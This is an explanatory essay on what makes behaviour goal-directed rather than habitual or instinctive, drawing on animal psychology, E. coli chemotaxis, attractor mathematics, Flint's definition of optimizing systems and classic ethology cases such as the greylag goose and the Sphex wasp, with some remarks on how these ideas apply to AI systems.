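# Goals, habits and instincts: how goal-directed animals and AI systems are

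## What counts as a goal, a habit, an instinct and a constraint

Behaviour is goal-directed when an animal, a person or a machine produces it to bring about an outcome. Psychologists, ethologists (biologists who study animal behaviour), philosophers and AI researchers all use the term, but not all in the same sense. Much behaviour that looks goal-directed has other causes. Some is inherited, some was learned in the past and persists, and some results from limits on what the system can see, remember or work out. The difference matters because these causes lead to different behaviour when circumstances change.

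An ordinary car journey can involve a goal, a habit and a constraint. Neuroskeptic (2020), in *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?*, describes someone who drives to work every morning, sets out one day for the shops on the other side of town, and arrives at the workplace instead. Suppose this happens on a day off. The wish to go shopping explains why the driver is in the car and why she turns round once she notices. Years of making the same turns at the same junctions explain her route. To explain why she noticed only in the office car park, one must add that her mind was on something else and that a person can attend closely to only so much at a time.

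### The terms

*GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, cites a common definition of a goal as an internal representation of a desired state, where a "state" can be an outcome, an event or a process. This breadth is useful because a system may aim to stay within a range or keep a cycle going. The mathematics of attractors (sets of states that a system moves towards from many starting points) may describe such goals better than a single end state does. A goal-directed action is one that an agent chooses because it expects the action to bring about an outcome that it currently wants.

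A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers whether or not the agent still wants the outcome. The lecture notes *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, describe how a habit forms. Each time an action performed in the presence of a stimulus is rewarded, the connection between stimulus and action grows stronger, until the stimulus alone triggers the action. The strength of the connection depends only on what the action led to in the past and how rewarding that was then, not on what the agent now wants or believes the action will do.

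Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* that a familiar setting brings the practised response to mind and that people tend to act on it, but that they can override it given enough motivation and opportunity. A habit is therefore not a compulsion, and it need not work against a person's goals. For example, reaching for the seatbelt on getting into a car makes a person safer. Wood and colleagues call such a habit "goal aligned", meaning that it serves the goal of safety even though no conscious or unconscious thought of safety has to trigger it each time.

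An instinct is a response or behavioural tendency that is typical of a species and develops without the animal learning it from its consequences. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) contrasts an insect flying towards light with a rat finding its way out of an intricate maze, which seems to take memory, learning and inference. Habits and instincts can both run without reference to the outcome, but a habit comes from rewards in the individual's own past, while an instinct comes from the reproductive success of the individual's ancestors.

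A constraint is a limit on what a system can sense, remember, compute or do. It shapes behaviour without being a goal, just as the driver was inattentive without trying to be.

The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems that makes actions followed by reward more likely. A policy is the rule, explicit or learned, that gives a system's action in each situation, regardless of what causes the system to follow it. "At this junction, turn left" is part of a driver's policy whether she worked it out from a map this morning or has not thought about it for ten years. Two systems can therefore share a policy in every observed situation and still behave differently in the next one.

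### Belief and desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for deciding when an animal's action is goal-directed. The belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants the outcome. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes belief-like states as defining which states of the world are most probable, and desire-like states as defining which are most valuable. A rat's lever press is goal-directed only if it depends on both the rat's knowledge that pressing yields food and its current desire for food. Experimenters can test the belief criterion by changing what the action causes, and the desire criterion by making the outcome unwanted after training (outcome devaluation). In each case, they check whether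 the action changes too.

*Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that fails the belief criterion. The pigeon pecked at a small visual stimulus that reliably signalled food. Then the arrangement changed so that pecking the stimulus cancelled the food. The pigeon kept pecking, lost the food trial after trial, and eventually stopped. As soon as it stopped, food followed the stimulus again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and such cycles often continue indefinitely.

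Food arrives on the trials without a peck, and those trials start the pecking again. An animal that tracked what its pecks caused would learn instead that not pecking brings food. This cycle counts against a suggestion by Allen and Bekoff, critics of Heyes and Dickinson, that an animal in this position might reasonably go on believing that approach brings food, since it still gets food some of the time.

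Heyes and Dickinson point out that evolution can make an animal's behaviour look rational in its natural surroundings when no reasoning lies behind it, so we can't identify a goal just by asking whether the behaviour suits its purpose. It is more informative to observe behaviour when the usual relation between action and outcome no longer holds, as on the driver's day off. On a working day, nobody could have told from her route whether she was pursuing a goal or following a habit.

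One weakness of these criteria is that a failed test may only mean that the experimenter changed the wrong thing. Dickinson and Dawson found that a shift from hunger to thirst changes what rats do, but only if the rats have already had the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who assumed that thirst alone would alter the rats' desire for sugar solution could find no change in the response that earns it and wrongly conclude that the response is not goal-directed.

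Okasha instead objects that requiring causal knowledge is too strict. An animal might act from something like belief and desire without being able to learn which of its actions produces which reward. Okasha prefers to call behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible, but concedes that this criterion is vaguer.

Another of Okasha's examples, the *Portia* spider, shows how much vaguer the test of apparent intelligence is. After what looks like a careful survey of the ground, the spider makes detours around obstacles to reach its prey, losing sight of it on the way. An observer judging by apparent intelligence would credit it with a plan, but according to Okasha, experiments found no planning. The spider picks its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb based on whether it sees horizontal lines. Okasha agrees that settling such cases generally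 takes experiments, and the 1990 criteria are better for designing them because they specify in advance what to change and which result would count against a goal.

### Whose goal?

People can also disagree about a behaviour's goal because they mean different things by "goal". They may mean what natural selection or a designer shaped the system to achieve, an outcome that the system itself represents and pursues, or an aim that an observer finds it useful to attribute to the system.

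Freshwater plankton show that the goal of a behaviour can differ from its function, meaning the benefit it brings. They change their depth over the day, and experiments with artificial light can establish that they follow light intensity. In 1973 the philosopher Wright called constant light the goal of this movement and distinguished it from the movement's function. Okasha keeps the distinction but corrects some of the biology, arguing that selection probably favoured a benefit that goes along with light level, such as avoiding predators. The plankton would presumably keep adjusting their depth in a tank with a lamp and no predators.

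Biologists often deliberately describe evolutionary functions as goals. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and one can explain this by saying that they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha thinks that the bee does not really want anything, and that "goal" here means evolutionary function. He still defends the usage as a short way of saying that most of an organism's traits serve its reproduction. The danger is mistaking it for a description of what happens inside the bee.

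An AI system's design objective can likewise differ from its own goals. The design objective is what its developers built or trained it to do well at. Its own goals, if it has any, are the outcomes it represents and pursues. A program could trade shares profitably without representing wealth as something to gain, much as insects maintain elaborate societies without representing those societies as something to achieve. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". So knowing what a system was rewarded for is not enough to establish what goals it has, if any.

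Dennett is also the main defender of goals in the observer's sense. His "intentional stance" means predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and he doubts that there is a sharp line between having them and behaving as if one did. But too many systems have goals in this sense. Ernest Nagel and other philosophers of the mid-twentieth century tried to define goal-directedness by outward behaviour, as reaching the same end by different routes and in spite of disturbances. They then had to exclude a marble, which rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever one lets it go. Okasha judges that these attempts failed, because behaviour alone leaves open which goal, if any, a process has. Someone following the car on the driver's day off, for example, would have been certain that her goal was to reach the office. Describing goals mathematically does not by itself solve the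 problem, since practically any behaviour maximises some function if the observer may choose the function afterwards. Every formal measure of goal-directedness has to deal with this difficulty.

Okasha tentatively suggests that if goal-directed processes have anything real in common, it is most likely an inner representation of the goal that helps to cause the behaviour. The belief and desire criteria are meant to detect this kind of goal.

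### Agency by degrees

A system can meet these conditions more or less fully, and in some respects but not others. One list from AI safety research divides goal-directed agency into six traits, each a matter of degree.

| Trait | What a system with much of it does | What having little of it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A detailed model of the world that leaves out the system itself |
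| Planning | Considers a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones | Considering only a few set types of plan |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | Acting on a rule whatever the outcome |
| Scale | Takes into account effects that are distant in space and time | Ignoring everything but immediate, local effects |
| Coherence | Works as a unit towards the plan it judges best | Internal conflict, or goals that keep changing |
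| Flexibility | Adapts its plan as circumstances change | Repeating the same pattern regardless |

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigation system has a little consequentialism, because it reroutes drivers according to traffic, but little of the other traits. Animals can be strong on one trait and weak on another. Okasha describes ants infected with a parasite, the liver fluke. An infected ant forages as other ants do, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. The example illustrates low coherence well, although Okasha is discussing the purposes for which the ant's and the fluke's traits evolved, not anything the ant represents.

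According to the list, people are far from fully consequentialist because they often obey moral rules, or rules about what kinds of reasoning to accept. In the discussion that followed, a reader objected that people depart from consequentialism much more broadly, since they also act out of habit or instinct, because an activity is rewarding in itself, or because they are imitating someone else.

Someone who refuses to tell a profitable lie may have considered the consequences and decided not to act on them, whereas the driver at the junction never considered them. If moral rules were the only thing that kept people from pursuing outcomes, the exceptions would be few and mostly deliberate. But habit and imitation can affect any hour of an ordinary day, so the objection matters more than it may seem to. It also suggests scoring actions and not only agents, since the same driver can follow a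 familiar route one minute and plan a new one the next.

### Two positions

None of these definitions settles how much of behaviour goals explain. In *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020) argue that behaviour, including habit, is the pursuit of goals under constraints. They argue that habitual behaviour responds to changes in how valuable a goal is and how likely the behaviour is to attain it. If it responds more slowly than other behaviour, this is probably because people pay less attention to the consequences of routine actions. On this account, the driver had two goals. Getting into the car in the morning activated the goal of driving to work, and she did not exert enough control to suppress that goal, so it overrode the goal of shopping.

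Opponents of the goal account hold that habits and instincts are causes in their own right, which the agent's goals don't capture. Wood and colleagues defend this view for habits. Their main objection to the goal account is that it can't be refuted, because whenever an experimenter rules out one goal, a defender can propose another. Neuroskeptic similarly worries that Kruglanski and Szumowska have replaced stimulus-triggered behaviour with stimulus-triggered goals, and that it is unclear how the two accounts' predictions would differ. The dispute is still open. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a commentary on Wood and colleagues, objects that they dismissed goal-directed explanations too easily.

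The charge is fair against the claim that some goal or other lies behind every act. It has less force against a specific, named goal, because a named goal has consequences. One, which Wood and colleagues note themselves, is that people can reach a goal by many interchangeable means, while a habit consists of one specific response. If the driver had the goal of getting to the office, she should take another street when she finds the road closed, but if she was acting on habit, she should have no next move until she remembers the shops. The test is imperfect, though, because a closed road would also make her pay attention, and on the goal account that alone could remind her of shopping.

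Evidence from tiredness has the same problem. Wood and colleagues report that time pressure, stress and fatigue disrupt the deliberate pursuit of goals and leave habits largely intact. We would expect this if habits were a separate system, but we would expect roughly the same if a tired person were pursuing an old goal without noticing that it was out of date.

A cleaner test would be to change the value of an outcome and observe the next response, before the animal has any new experience of the action and its results. If the response changes to match the new value, the animal was pursuing a goal. If the response continues and fades only after going unrewarded many times, a stored response is the better explanation. To test for an instinct, the experimenter can interrupt a routine, or remove the thing it normally acts on, and see whether the animal adjusts. An animal that doesn't adjust may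 still be pursuing a goal but be unable to sense or remember that the situation has changed, so the experimenter also has to find out what the animal can notice.

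## A bacterium following food, and goals that are not single states

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards higher concentrations of certain nutrients, a behaviour called chemotaxis. It has no nervous system, and biologists know its machinery in unusual detail, so it shows how goal-directed a simple mechanism can appear. Judging whether an organism is pursuing a goal requires knowing what it can sense, and researchers have measured the rate at which *E. coli* senses information, in bits per second.

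### Runs, tumbles and a short memory

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. While they all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When one or more of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles", which leaves it pointing in a roughly random direction. Because the cell can't steer, it can affect where it goes only by changing how soon it tumbles.

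*An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (2026) explains that a bacterium can climb a gradient without sensing which way it points. If the concentration of an attractant has been rising, the next tumble tends to come later. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, and the cell gradually moves toward higher concentrations. According to Clark and Grant (2005), in *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise*, runs down the gradient are about as long as runs where the concentration is uniform, so the cell makes progress more by prolonging runs up the gradient than by shortening runs down it.

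The cell is too small to compare concentrations reliably between its two ends, so it has to compare them over time. Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, found that the comparison covers about the last four seconds. The cell weights the most recent second positively and the three seconds before it negatively, and responds to the difference.

The comparison works as follows:

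1. Attractant molecules bind to receptors in the cell's membrane. This lowers the activity of CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors.
2. CheA normally adds phosphate to a small protein called CheY, and CheY with phosphate makes the flagella reverse. With CheA less active, the cell tumbles less and the run continues.
3. An enzyme called CheR adds methyl groups (small chemical tags) to inactive receptors, which makes them more active. Another, CheB, removes methyl groups from active receptors, which makes them less active.
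4. Over roughly ten seconds, CheA returns to its earlier level of activity, even if the attractant is still there. The cell has adapted and can respond to the next change.

The methyl groups are the cell's memory. They change slowly, so they reflect the concentration of a few seconds ago, while binding reflects the concentration now. Mutants without CheR and CheB still respond to the past second much as normal cells do, but Segall and colleagues found that they do not compare it with the seconds before.

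Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, identified step 4 as a method that engineers also use. In simplified form, with *a* for CheA's activity, *a*₀ for its resting level, *m* for the amount of methylation and *k* for a constant:

dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

When attractant pushes *a* below *a*₀, methylation rises, which pushes *a* back up. Methylation stops changing only when *a* equals *a*₀. The concentration of attractant does not appear in the equation, so the resting activity is the same at any steady concentration. Engineers call this integral feedback because *m* is the running total, or integral, of past deviations. Andrews, Yi and Iglesias (2006), in *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, add that activity still returns to its resting level when the amounts of the proteins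 involved change greatly, though the time it takes to return changes. Adaptation fails when very strong stimuli saturate the receptors.

This loop holds the activity of an enzyme steady. Nothing in it represents food or the location of food, and the cell may not even be following food. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* summarises experiments that Julius Adler published in 1969. Some chemicals that the bacteria consume in large amounts failed to attract them, while some that they cannot use at all did. Some mutants were no longer attracted to a chemical but could still consume it. As with the plankton that follow light, the benefit of the behaviour differs from what the behaviour tracks. Adler's conclusion may be too strong, however, since *Bacterial Chemotaxis* cites later evidence that metabolism also has some influence on chemotaxis in *E. coli*.

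### How much the cell can sense

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, asked how fast a cell could possibly climb, given how much information it obtains. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They derived this limit for shallow gradients:

v_d / v₀ ≤ F √(ln 2 · I / 12D)

Here *v_d* is the speed of the uphill drift, *v*₀ is the swimming speed, *I* is the information rate in bits per second, and *D* measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course. *F* depends on the pattern of runs and tumbles and is about 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, a hundredth of a bit per second is enough for a cell to climb at about 6% of its swimming speed. To know before each tumble whether it was heading uphill, a cell would need about one bit per run, or roughly a hundred times as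 much.

The researchers then measured how much information real cells obtain. They fixed cells in place, raised and lowered the attractant in small steps, and used a fluorescent signal to follow CheA's response. They also tracked free cells swimming in gradients. In shallow gradients, the cells obtained on the order of 0.01 bits per second and climbed at about 66% of the highest speed this information allows.

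*E. coli* captures little of the information that arriving molecules carry. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) found that CheA's activity encoded at best about 1.4% of that information in very shallow gradients. The share rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient, but only because even a poor sensor does tolerably well when the signal is strong. Most of the loss comes from slow fluctuations in CheA's own activity, which are much larger than the randomness of the arriving molecules. These results contradict a 1977 paper by the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell, who worked out how accurately any cell could measure a concentration, given that molecules reach it at random, and argued that bacteria come close to this limit.

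The hundredfold loss of information has a much smaller effect on speed. In simulations, an ideal cell that used every arriving molecule climbed the chemical gradient only a few times faster, as Endres (2026) reports in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, a commentary on this work. Endres also cites earlier studies suggesting that the cells may not need to do better.

The aim of reaching attractant explains the direction of the drift, but not why a cell spends so much of its time swimming the wrong way. That follows from what the cell can sense and from its inability to steer. Why evolution has not produced a better sensor is an open question. Perhaps receptors that work over a very wide range of concentrations are bound to be noisy, or a better sensor would use more energy than it helped the cell gain. The cells may also face other demands, such as staying near a peak. Mattingly and colleagues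 suggest that if some individual cells or mutants came much closer to the physical limit, the noise would not be an unavoidable result of how the sensor is built. Energy use or competing demands would then be the likelier explanation.

### A spread around the peak

Clark and Grant calculated which response to past concentrations would be best for climbing a gradient and which would be best for staying at the top, and found that the two conflict. The response that gives the fastest climb at first leaves the population gathered where attractant is scarce. When two cells pass each other on a slope, the one heading down has come from a richer place. If every past measurement counts positively, that richer past makes the cell less likely to tumble, so it keeps going down. The response that gathers cells most tightly at the peak sends them downhill at first. When Clark and Grant gave weight to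 both tasks, the resulting response closely resembled the measured one, which weights the last second positively and the three seconds before it negatively. The agreement is impressive, although their model has only one dimension and they chose the two criteria themselves.

Even with this compromise, the cells keep running and tumbling instead of stopping at the peak, and the population settles into a distribution that is densest where conditions are best. In the simulations from *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, a cell with an adapting response swings back and forth around the peak. Voliotis, Rosko and colleagues (2022) found in *Steady-state running rate sets the speed and accuracy of accumulation* that a cell's baseline tendency to run affects both how fast a population responds to a gradient and how widely it spreads.

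Hu and Tu (2014), in *Behaviors and Strategies of Bacterial Navigation in Chemical and Nonchemical Gradients*, describe how *E. coli* approaches a preferred, intermediate pH from both sides. Its Tar receptors respond to falling pH as they would to an attractant, and its Tsr receptors respond that way to rising pH. The cells gather where the two effects balance, again with a measurable spread, and the preferred pH shifts when the ratio of Tar to Tsr changes.

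### Targets, basins and attractors

If the cells have a goal here, it is a region. In *The ground of optimization*, AI safety researcher Alex Flint defines an optimizing system in a way that allows for this. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes the surroundings, so for *E. coli* it would be the cells, the chamber and the gradient.

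Flint's simplest example of an optimizing system is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because they have no target. If someone moves one of them, they come to rest somewhere else. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either. It keeps water in a bottle but does not bring spilled water back, so its basin (the set of states from which the water ends up in the bottle) is no larger than its target.

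Flint notes that this is nearly the mathematical idea of an attractor. One critic replied that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system pushed to another point in the basin just starts again from there. The critic is right about the logic, but the clause is still useful to experimenters, because they find where the basin ends by pushing the system.

Attractors come in several kinds, and a goal could correspond to any of them.

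| Kind | Where the system ends up | Example | After a small push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | In one state, where it stays | A marble in a round bowl | It returns to the same state |
| Range | Somewhere in a set of states, with no pull towards any one of them | A marble in a dish with a flat bottom | It returns to the range, perhaps at a different place |
| Limit cycle | On a loop of states that it repeats | The swing of a pendulum clock | It returns to the loop, perhaps ahead of or behind its old timing |
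| Strange attractor | In a bounded set of states that it moves through without ever repeating itself exactly | Edward Lorenz's simplified equations for air heated from below | It returns to the set but follows a different path through it |

With a strange attractor, we can predict only the region a system will stay in. Two systems that start in almost the same state soon drift apart within that region, so nobody can forecast the exact state far ahead.

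A repeating motion is a limit cycle only if the system returns to it after a push, as a clock does when its mechanism restores the pendulum to its usual swing. Flint correctly denies that a satellite in orbit is an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit, but later in the essay he wrongly gives the satellite as an example of a limit cycle. The same test applies to the cycles and attractor regions that researchers have reported in the repeating or wandering output of language models left to run.

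Attractors also don't describe what a system avoids. A repeller is a state from which small disturbances grow, so that the system moves away, like a marble balanced on an upturned bowl. In an online discussion of goal-directedness, one commenter proposed treating the dangers and obstacles that animals steer away from as repellers. A zebra that sees crocodiles gathering on the riverbank may not cross that day. The comparison is helpful but loose. Being eaten is not a repeller in the mathematical sense, because the zebra can't leave that state. It has to turn away in advance, which requires either a prediction or an inherited alarm response. *E. coli* can avoid harmful chemicals without either, because repellents make it tumble more, and it drifts away.

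### A goal that keeps moving

A small worked example shows what changes when the goal is a cycle. Let *r* be a point's distance from a centre and θ its angle around that centre, and let the point move by these rules:

dr/dt = r(1 − r²)  
dθ/dt = 1

Inside the circle *r* = 1, the first expression is positive (0.375 at *r* = 0.5), so the point moves outwards. Outside the circle, it is negative (−6 at *r* = 2), so the point moves inwards. It is zero on the circle and at the centre. A small deviation from the circle shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t), while a small deviation from the centre grows in proportion to e^t. The centre is therefore a repeller and the circle a limit cycle. The point approaches the circle from every start except the exact centre, and the second rule keeps it going round once every 2π (about 6.28) units of time.

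The rules correct the point's distance from the centre but not its timing. If something knocks the point off the circle, it returns, but if something pushes it a quarter of the way forward along the circle, it stays a quarter-turn ahead permanently.

A utility is a number that measures how much a system wants something. A utility over positions can explain why the point goes to the circle and stays on it, but not why it keeps moving. For example, −(r − 1)² is highest on the circle, but every position there scores the same. Other utilities over positions have the same limitation, because the average score over a full lap can't exceed the score of the best position on the circle, so standing still at that position would be at least as good as circling. For circling to be strictly better, the utility has to apply to whole trajectories. A utility that penalizes the point at each moment for being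 off the circle and for turning at any rate other than 1 would work.

Another possibility is that the system cannot stop. A glider pilot who wants to stay near a hilltop has to circle it, although hovering would serve the purpose equally well. A utility over positions is then enough to describe the goal, and the pilot's inability to hover explains the movement.

A thermostat is like the glider. If it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, the temperature of a house on a cold day rises to 21, falls to 19 and rises again. At 20 degrees the temperature may be rising or falling, so a full description of the state must include whether the heating is on. This full state follows a limit cycle. But the householder only wants the temperature to stay between 19 and 21, and a utility of 1 inside that band and 0 outside it captures this goal completely. The rise and fall come from the two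 switching points. On a mild day, when it is 20 degrees outdoors, the house can stay at 20, which satisfies the householder just as well.

An observer with only a recording of the motion could not tell a system that aims to circle from one that merely can't stand still. The observer would have to intervene, either by giving the system a way to stop or by blocking its path to see whether it finds another way round. Without such a test, the earlier objection applies to a utility over trajectories, because an observer can choose one afterwards to fit any behaviour.

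### The marble in the bowl

Flint's definition counts a marble in a bowl as an optimizing system, so it has the same problem as Nagel's. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem, since it arises for almost anything that settles into a steady state. If we accepted all such things as goal-directed, we would also assign the wrong goal to a broken system. For example, a faulty thermostat that held a house at 35 degrees would count as aiming at 35.

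Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring several independent variables in the system, and Bedau tests successive versions of this idea. If at least two independent variables must govern the behaviour, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because its length varies with the temperature. If two independent forces must restore the goal state, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both pull it to the lowest point. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnet, but it also excludes a real case of goal-directed behaviour. A mammal's kidneys and muscles keep its blood at about 90% water, yet each responds to the blood and not to the other. Nagel's final version requires the system's own structure to produce the balance between disturbing and restoring forces, as in a steam engine whose governor stops working when someone disconnects it.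 The marble still meets this requirement, because the bowl stops returning it if someone smashes the bowl.

Bedau blames the failure on trying to define goals without mentioning value. Including value would distinguish the bacterium from the marble, since reaching nutrients is good for a bacterium and nothing is good for a marble. But Adler's cells are hard to explain this way, because they swam towards chemicals that were of no use to them. Value seems to identify what the behaviour is for, which may differ from what the system pursues.

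Flint counts the marble as an optimizing system and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A barrier would stop the marble, but a robot trying to get the marble to the bottom could lift it over. The robot is also easier to redirect, because a tiny change to its memory would give it a different target and leave its abilities intact, while redirecting the marble would require reshaping the bowl. Flint calls this retargetability, and it may be a more useful measure for *E. coli* than the ability to overcome obstacles. Changing the ratio of Tar to Tsr leads the cells to a different pH using the same machinery.

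Two replies to Flint argue that his definition misses something else. One defines agency as optimization plus learning. An agent can steer towards its goal in many possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. If the definition leaves out learning, the critic argues, a pandemic and runaway climate warming count as optimizers in the same sense as an AI system, although the remedies are quite different. By this standard *E. coli* has very little agency. It adapts to many different background concentrations of attractant, but the rule linking a rise in attractant to a longer run stays the same.

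The other reply is that optimization can take a single step. To find the lowest point of x² − 6x, a program can start with a guess and move downhill until it reaches 3. It can also take the derivative, 2x − 6, set it to zero and solve for x. The second method doesn't approach the target gradually and can't recover from a disturbance. If someone changes the 6 in the derivative to an 8 before the program solves for x, it gets 4 instead of 3. This method is still plainly optimization, so the definition, which describes how a system behaves over time, can miss a choice that the system works out internally and makes once. This matters for goal-directed action as the belief and desire criteria define it, because an animal that chooses by predicting outcomes may need to choose only once.

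### Direction from outside, control from inside

The bacterium also differs from the marble in where control over its movement lies. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that a goal-directed thing gets its direction from a larger field that surrounds it. A dung beetle rolls its ball straight away from the dung heap, over stones and through grass, guided by polarised light in the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the heap. The beetle's brain is necessary, but on its own it holds no information about which way to go.

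On this view, even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom. The rock lacks agency, however, because agency requires the directing field to be inside the thing that moves. Babcock and McShea compare a swimmer whom a current carries out to sea with one who swims out to get away from noisy children. Both end up far from the shore, but only the second swimmer's own wants control the movement. They hold that agency increases with the number and depth of these layers of internal control. *E. coli* has some agency because it controls its flagella.

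The idea that direction comes from outside fits the measurements well. The hundredth of a bit per second passes from the gradient to the cell, and without that information the cell would wander at random. The account of agency is harder to apply. As evidence of layers inside *E. coli*, Babcock and McShea point to its wall, the cytoplasm within the wall and the genome within the cytoplasm. But the mutants that lack the enzymes CheR and CheB have all these layers and still can't compare the present with the past, so counting layers doesn't show whether a cell can make that comparison.

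## The goose, the digger wasp and the raccoon: behaviour shaped by instinct

An animal with a brain can carry out much longer sequences of behaviour than a bacterium's runs and tumbles. An experimenter can test whether a goal guides such a sequence by interrupting it halfway through, as ethologists did in the 1930s with a goose retrieving an egg.

### An egg outside the nest

Greylag geese nest on the ground, where an egg can easily end up outside the nest. In 1938 Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of ethology, described how a brooding goose retrieves it. She looks at the egg, stretches her neck out over it, places the underside of her bill behind it and draws it back towards her. Because an egg doesn't roll straight, her bill also moves from side to side, which keeps the egg from slipping away.

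When Lorenz and Tinbergen took the egg away while the goose was pulling it back to the nest, she typically kept drawing her head back with nothing under her bill, but the side-to-side movements stopped. Those movements were also missing when she rolled a wooden cylinder, which stayed on a straight course. The continued pull seems to count against the natural description of the goose as wanting the egg back in the nest.

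Lorenz and Tinbergen concluded that the retrieval has two components. The pull towards the chest is a fixed pattern that runs to its end once started. The sideways balancing depends on moment-to-moment feedback from the feel of the egg. If the egg disappears, the balancing stops but the pull continues. This suggests that the goose's nervous system registers the loss, but that the pull doesn't depend on that information.

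The online simulation *Fixed Action Pattern* explains the pull differently. It models the goose as a control system, which acts to keep something it senses at a set level, and the simulated goose also keeps pulling when the egg suddenly vanishes. A system that pulls until the egg feels close enough may never get the signal to stop if there is no egg to feel. Pulling without an egg therefore doesn't prove that the movement is preprogrammed. A better test would be to hold the egg back slightly during the pull. The goose should pull harder if feedback controls the movement, but not if the movement is preprogrammed.

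"Fixed" also turned out to be too strong a word. From the late 1960s, the ethologist George Barlow argued that such movements vary between individuals and between performances. He proposed calling them "modal action patterns" because they have a typical form around which performances vary. This variation makes a movement goal-directed only if it depends on what the movement is achieving, as it does in the sideways balancing but apparently not in the pull.

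### What sets an instinct off

Ethologists call the feature that triggers such a pattern a releasing stimulus, and it is often much simpler than the object that matters to the animal. A pike will hunt a shiny, silvery object pulled through the water. Gulls will try to incubate many rounded objects that are not eggs. Müller's *The Foundations of Cognition* recommends a film showing how many different things a goose will treat as an egg.

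The trigger can be hard to identify. Lorenz and Tinbergen moved cardboard silhouettes over young birds and reported that any silhouette with a short neck, like a hawk's, alarmed the birds, whatever the shape of its wings and tail. Wolfgang Schleidt later found that turkeys were most alarmed by whichever shape they had seen least often. At least in turkeys, the apparently inherited recognition of hawks was partly the result of getting used to common shapes.

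Some artificial stimuli trigger instinctive behaviour more strongly than natural ones. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, which prompts the parent to feed them. They peck even more at a thin red rod with white bands, although it looks very little like a gull. An oystercatcher will choose to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own. Selection explains this mistake more easily than a goal does, since a bird that represented the survival of its chicks as a goal would have good reason to prefer its own egg. If the eggs a bird meets are all of roughly normal size, a preference for larger ones does no harm, and selection would not have set an upper limit. The response follows a cue that normally accompanies the benefit, as it did in the bacteria that swam towards chemicals they could not use.

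Showing that a response is unlearned is hard. Verplanck (1955), in *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?*, points out that learned behaviour can have all the usual signs of innateness, such as rigidity, usefulness and resistance to change. The remaining criterion is that the animal performs the behaviour at the first opportunity, without any chance to have learned it. Since no experimenter can rule out every kind of learning, Verplanck concludes that there is no meaningful distinction between learned and innate behaviour. This goes too far, because an experimenter can rule out particular kinds of learning, including learning from the consequences of the response, which is the kind that matters here.

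Verplanck is more convincing on how closely inheritance and learning can combine. He retells a story, which he calls apocryphal, about a male stickleback that had repeatedly courted a female confined in a glass tube. The male then courted the empty tube. When the experimenter moved the tube along behind him, the fish led it to his nest and swam through the nest, as he would for a female. If the story is true, experience had given the male a new trigger for a courtship routine he had not learned.

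### The wasp and the moved cricket

The most famous example of mindless instinct is the behaviour of a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young and brings it to the entrance of her burrow. She leaves it there, goes in alone, comes out and drags it inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, wrote in a 1963 book on the brain that one experimenter repeated this forty times and that the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. He compared her behaviour to computer subroutines.

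The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called Wooldridge's account one of his favourite passages and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett used the story for thirty years, partly to ask whether people might also be sphexish in less obvious ways.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and her behaviour did not change. But in another colony of the same species, the wasps took the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Fabre regarded them as exceptions. Wooldridge probably took the story from a popular biology book from 1931, which mentions in the same paragraph an American *Sphex* that stopped repeating the routine. Wooldridge left this out, along with Fabre's name, which made the story harder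 to check.

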